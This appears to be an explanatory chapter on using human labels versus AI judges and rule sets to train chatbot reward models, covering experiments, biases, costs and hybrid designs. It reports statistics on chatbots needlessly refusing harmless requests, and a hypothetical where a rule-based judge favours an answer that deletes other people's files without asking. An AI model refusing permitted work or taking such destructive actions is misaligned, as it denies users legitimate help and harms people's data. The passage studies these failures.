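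A judge's repeated ratings match each other more closely than they match people's ratings. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) had two people and a language model apply the same definitions to 30 comments made to trainee surgeons. Repeated runs of the model agreed at 0.92 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the people's average was 0.79 on whether a comment was actionable and 0.75 on clarity, close to the agreement between the two people. With only 30 comments, the true figure for clarity could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.92.

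### Two experiments that point different ways

Mu and colleagues trained one chatbot with human safety labels and another with their rules. The human labellers had worked on similar prompts for several months and knew the policies. For each prompt, they collected four answers, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. A third chatbot learned only to be helpful. These are the results for the largest models:

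| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Safe answers to unsafe prompts from real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The first two columns come from human evaluation of answers to 353 prompts, 283 of them harmless. At these rates, the rule-trained chatbot gave about ten unsafe answers and refused about eight harmless requests, while the one trained on human labels gave no unsafe answers and refused about 43 harmless requests. The last column comes from an automatic check on 790 prompts. Two other automatic tools also found about four times as many unsafe answers from the rule-trained chatbot as from the other. Which chatbot is better depends on how many needless refusals a developer would accept to prevent one unsafe answer.

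The human evaluators were researchers on the team. They didn't know which model had written each answer, but they applied the same policy that the rules expressed. They also decided which prompts were harmless, and those decisions had a large effect. Of the 283 prompts they judged harmless, 198 came from XSTest, a public test of over-refusal. An automatic check found that the chatbot trained on human labels refused 4.5% of the XSTest prompts, or about nine. If the evaluators saw a similar rate, the other 34 or so refusals were among the remaining 85 prompts, which came from real chats. A moderation model had flagged all 85 as unsafe before the researchers judged them harmless, and outsiders might have found some of those refusals reasonable.

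The experiment also used the rules as a direct reward, but used the human labels to train a reward model first. It therefore compares two training systems, and the labels may explain only part of the difference.

Li and colleagues, who built the Rule Adapter, did compare labels on the same pairs. They took pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences, and relabelled them by averaging the scores on five selected rules. They then trained reward models on each version and tested them on RewardBench's 740 safety pairs. The first row shows Skywork-8B, evidently the starting model here as in their main experiment:

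| Training labels | Overall safety score | Questions to refuse | Safe prompts to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
| 1,000 human | 92.4 | 76.1 | 95.8 |
| 1,000 by rule | 93.6 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| 5,000 human | 91.2 | 72.8 | 94.0 |
| 5,000 by rule | 93.7 | 90.1 | 89.6 |

Each result averages two random samples of the data. With 5,000 pairs, the rule-based labels led to about 30 more correct test pairs than the human labels on prompts that call for a refusal, and 11 fewer on prompts that call for an answer. The overall score rose partly because two-thirds of the test prompts call for a refusal. If more than about 58% had called for an answer, the human labels would have scored higher. Most requests to an ordinary chatbot are harmless, though few contain the alarming words that make the benchmark's harmless prompts difficult.

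Rules reduced over-refusal in one experiment and seem to have increased it in the other, most likely because the two sets of rules cover different things. Mu and colleagues sorted the prompts first, and their rules for harmless requests penalised refusals. Li and colleagues used a pool that contained only safety rules. A refusal can't encourage piracy or reveal private data, so it tends to score well on such rules even when the request is harmless.

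The human labels also differed in that HH-RLHF compares responses on helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and labels that reward helpfulness discourage refusing. Relabelling replaced both kinds with a safety judgement. The training method may also have contributed, since relabelling, unlike direct reward, can't penalise a refusal that appears in no pair. No experiment has separated these causes. Adding a few rules against needless refusals to the pool and relabelling the same 5,000 pairs would be a simple test of the first cause.

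### Machine feedback in 2023 and now

Lee and colleagues made the main early comparison of human and machine labels. Their judge was PaLM 2, a Google language model, which chose between answers without a detailed rule set. They measured how well reward models trained on each kind of label predicted new human choices, and then asked people to evaluate the finished language models:

| Task and measure | Human labels | Machine labels |
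|---|---|---|
| Summaries: reward model accuracy | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: reward model accuracy | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: reward model accuracy | 72.1% | 69.7% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

Reward models trained on machine labels predicted people's choices less well on every task than those trained on human labels, but the language models trained with them did about as well or better. Lee and colleagues point out that the test choices came from the same source as the human training labels, so some of the human-label models' extra accuracy may reflect those labellers' habits. In another test, labels from a simple prompt gave a more accurate reward model than labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning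 (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred summaries from the model trained with the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time. Reward-model accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between sources of labels.

PaLM 2 matched 78% of the human choices on summaries, while people labelling that dataset agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. The comparison is biased in PaLM 2's favour, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident.

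Judges have improved since then. On Huang and colleagues' legal pairs, GPT-4o chose the right answer 74.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 86.9% of the time. Claude reached 91.8% when given a reference answer. The test contains only pairs whose automatic label a person had confirmed, so it leaves out many of the cases where people and models disagree.

Asking the judges to write their own rubrics first did not reliably help. GPT-4o's score rose by about one point, Claude's fell by about one, and Kimi-K2.5's fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that models write generic criteria such as clarity and completeness, while legal annotators name the specific point of law that an answer must address.

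Human labels can improve as well. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and had the same people check training pairs under three conditions:

| What the labellers had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| The same, with machine-written notes and guidelines for each pair | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

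The notes described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. The full protocol required a web search for factual claims and had an AI assistant run any code, but the person made the final decision. Without this help, people added little more than the 0.1 points that models achieved alone in a related experiment. Human labels can therefore range from quick impressions to researched verdicts, and a fair comparison has to specify how they were produced.

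### Many people's habits and one model's

Human labellers have biases, such as favouring responses that give US hotline numbers. They are also few, and the 40 or so who worked on InstructGPT can't represent a chatbot's users in age, country and outlook. A single judge model also has biases, and they affect every label it produces.

Suppose 40 labellers each label an equal share of the relevant pairs, and four of them prefer answers with a US number. Those four reverse 10% of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on all the labels still learns to score the better answer 2.2 points higher. A judge with the same habit reverses every label, so the reward model learns the wrong preference. More labels from that judge only make the model learn the wrong preference more precisely.

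Human labellers' errors, like a judge's, don't cancel out if most labellers share a habit, though a judge's habit is easier to correct. People may favour longer summaries, for example. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rates of both trained summarisers over the starting model fell by 12 points.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes recent work on combining many biased machine labels with a few good human ones. A simple version estimates the size of the bias. Suppose the judge picks the more formal answer in 60% of 100,000 pairs. People also label 1,000 of those pairs, and in this sample the judge picks the formal answer 61% of the time, while people pick it 50% of the time. Subtracting the 11-point gap from 60% suggests that people would pick the formal answer in about 49% of all 100,000 pairs. This shows that the judge overrates formality, but it doesn't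 identify which labels are wrong.

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment that Meta reported on a research blog in September 2026. Meta's researchers removed a section from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then compared the replacements with the originals, in both orders. Both judges chose the AI-written section more often, in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for the task, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

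The rubrics rewarded breadth and fluency and penalised the human writers for leaving things out on purpose. An introduction that summarises the whole paper meets more criteria than one that only introduces it. Meta's researchers revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher. After seven rounds, the average gap on held-out papers had gone from 4.2 points in favour of the AI to 2.76 in favour of the experts, though only five papers were held out.

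The finding shows a bias only if the experts' sections are better. All 38 human judgements that Novaknown describes compared Meta's newly trained writer with its untrained version, and 18 of them came from researchers rating sections of their own papers. None tested whether readers prefer the originals. AI text can also be better than expert text. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-written reviews of journal articles better on every measure they could construct, even when compared with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had rated unusually highly. To find out whether its own judge has the bias, a team should have people compare expert and machine text without knowing which is which, and add those pairs to the gold set.

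### Where rules are weak

A rule can require a story to have an ending, but it can't be used to judge whether the ending is moving. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two ways of predicting how constructive people would find comments on a story. Predictions from small models trained on human ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with people's scores, and those from a group of prompted language models had 0.38, so even the better method explained less than a fifth of the variation. Individual taste is even harder to predict. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest with 61.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

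Code can count the lines of a limerick, and a language model can check whether they rhyme, but a limerick can pass both checks without being funny. Rules may even lead a judge to choose the duller answer. For example, the judge described earlier chose a cheerful reply over one in the style of the sarcastic Chandler.

**Cultural variation.** Addressing a stranger by first name is friendly in some countries and rude in others. The judge can allow for this only if the rule writer knows about it. A labeller from the right country will notice the problem without a rule, but only if the team has hired such a labeller. Once the rule exists, the judge can apply it to every prompt from that country, including those that would have gone to labellers unfamiliar with the custom.

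Human labellers can judge new kinds of request that the rules don't cover. Suppose users start asking a chatbot to tidy their shared folders, and the rules don't mention deleting other people's files. One answer deletes them and another asks first. A human labeller can see at once why asking first is better. A rule-based judge will at best abstain, and at worst it will apply a general rule about completing the task and rank the answer that deletes the files higher. The team can also use human labels on such requests as examples when writing the missing rule.

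### Cost and speed

Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine label costs $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The machine figure covers running GPT-4 twice, once with the answers in each order, with about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output each time. The human figure applies Google's labelling price of about $0.11 per 50 words to a text and two summaries totalling 304 words. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the system, training labellers or hiring experts.

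These are 2023 prices for one overall judgement per pair. A rule-based judge that checks 15 propositions separately on each of two answers makes 30 calls. If each call needed 830 tokens of input and a one-word reply, the label would have cost about 75 cents at the same token price, more than the human label. At a tenth of that price, it would cost 7.5 cents. Code checks and shorter prompts reduce the cost further. Asking about several propositions in one request does too, but it can reduce accuracy.

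The judge also needs some human labels to set up. Mu and colleagues labelled a gold set of only 518 answers, while their human labellers rated about 27,000. But checking every proposition on those 518 took as many as 10,900 yes-or-no decisions. This small set was still more useful with rules. A medium-sized chatbot trained on human ratings of just 518 answers refused 28.5% of harmless requests, compared with 6.3% for the one trained with rules. Different people labelled the smaller human set, so the comparison is approximate.

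If writing and testing the rules costs F, a human label costs c_h and a machine label costs c_m, the judge becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_h - c_m}$$

labels. With a start-up cost of $20,000 and the 2023 prices for single judgements, that takes about 33,000 labels. If each label needs a lawyer who charges $20 for it, 1,000 are enough, though lawyers would also have to write the rules and check the results, which raises F.

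The judge's speed advantage over human labellers is greatest when mistakes need fixing. Mu and colleagues had to audit their human labels every week to find gaps in the instructions, then explain each change to the labellers. For example, they asked for "diverse" answers and later had to define the word and supply examples. With the judge, they only had to correct the prompt and run the judge again.

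### Combining people and rules

Combining human and machine labels doesn't necessarily help. When Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both, the resulting summaries beat the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Other designs use people and machines for different tasks.

**People check the judge's labels.** This is how Huang and colleagues built their legal test set:

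1. Legal annotators write a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer.
2. Code scores answers where it can, and a language model scores the rest.
3. A program selects pairs in which the winner leads by at least 10% and ranks in the top half of the answers.
4. An annotator checks each pair against the rubric, and the team keeps it only if the annotator agrees with the label.

The process yielded 1,331 pairs. It saves little human reading, since someone still examines every pair, and it discards pairs the judge got wrong instead of correcting their labels. That suits a test set, where reliable labels matter more than a large number of them. A training set built this way would lack the difficult cases. As in an audit, checkers should choose a winner before they see the judge's label.

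**People guide the labelling model.** Liu and colleagues used human labels mainly to find and fix weaknesses in machine labelling. In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on human-labelled ones. They then looked for new pairs similar to those the model found difficult. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, the number of similar pairs they fetched was

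$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Eight new pairs were added for each pair the model put in the wrong order, four for each it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each it got right with 90% confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs after being shown similar pairs labelled by people. This produced about a million pairs.

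The researchers then applied the result to 40 million public pairs without further human work. They used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs to decide which labels to trust and which to send back to the language models. They kept 26 million of the pairs. Adding the rejected pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the largest model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original public labels were therefore probably backwards.

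**A router divides the pairs.** A program can also decide, before anyone labels a pair, whether it should go to a person or to the judge. Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs and can afford 1,000 human labels. The judge is right on 95% of 8,000 routine pairs and 65% of 2,000 difficult ones, and people are right 84% of the time on both:

| Where the 1,000 human labels go | Correct labels out of 10,000 |
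|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8,900 |
| Pairs chosen at random | 8,850 |
| Difficult pairs | 9,090 |

Having people label randomly chosen pairs makes the preference data slightly worse, because most of their labels replace more accurate ones from the rule-based judge. Sending only the difficult pairs to people helps if the program can identify those pairs and people label them more accurately than it does. Disagreement between graders can help identify difficult pairs. But people often disagree on the same pairs, and if their accuracy there fell to 65%, their labels would add nothing.

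### Which labels to automate

Labels are best suited to automation when people can write down the standard in advance and check a sample of the results. A person should confirm any label that could lead to serious harm if wrong, even if the judge is usually right. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

| What decides the label | Who should label | When to change the arrangement |
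|---|---|---|
| Word limits, formats, code that must pass tests | Code | The checker miscounts or the tests miss real faults |
| Apologies, insults and other features of a refusal | The judge, with regular human samples | The grader misses a type of insult or people dispute the definition |
| Whether to refuse or answer | The judge for clear cases, people for borderline ones | Needless refusals or unsafe answers increase |
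| Facts covered by a reference answer | The judge, with the reference | The reference is out of date or allows several answers |
| Medical, legal or employment advice | The judge proposes and an expert confirms | Experts rarely overturn a particular kind of label, so they can check a sample |
| Humour, style and the quality of a story | People, preferably several per pair | A reward model trained on their choices predicts new ones well |
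| Local customs and manners | People from the place concerned | They agree on a rule that the judge applies correctly |
| A new kind of request | People | The same reasons keep recurring and the team can turn them into rules |
| A small dataset for a single use | People | The team expects to need many more labels of the same kind |
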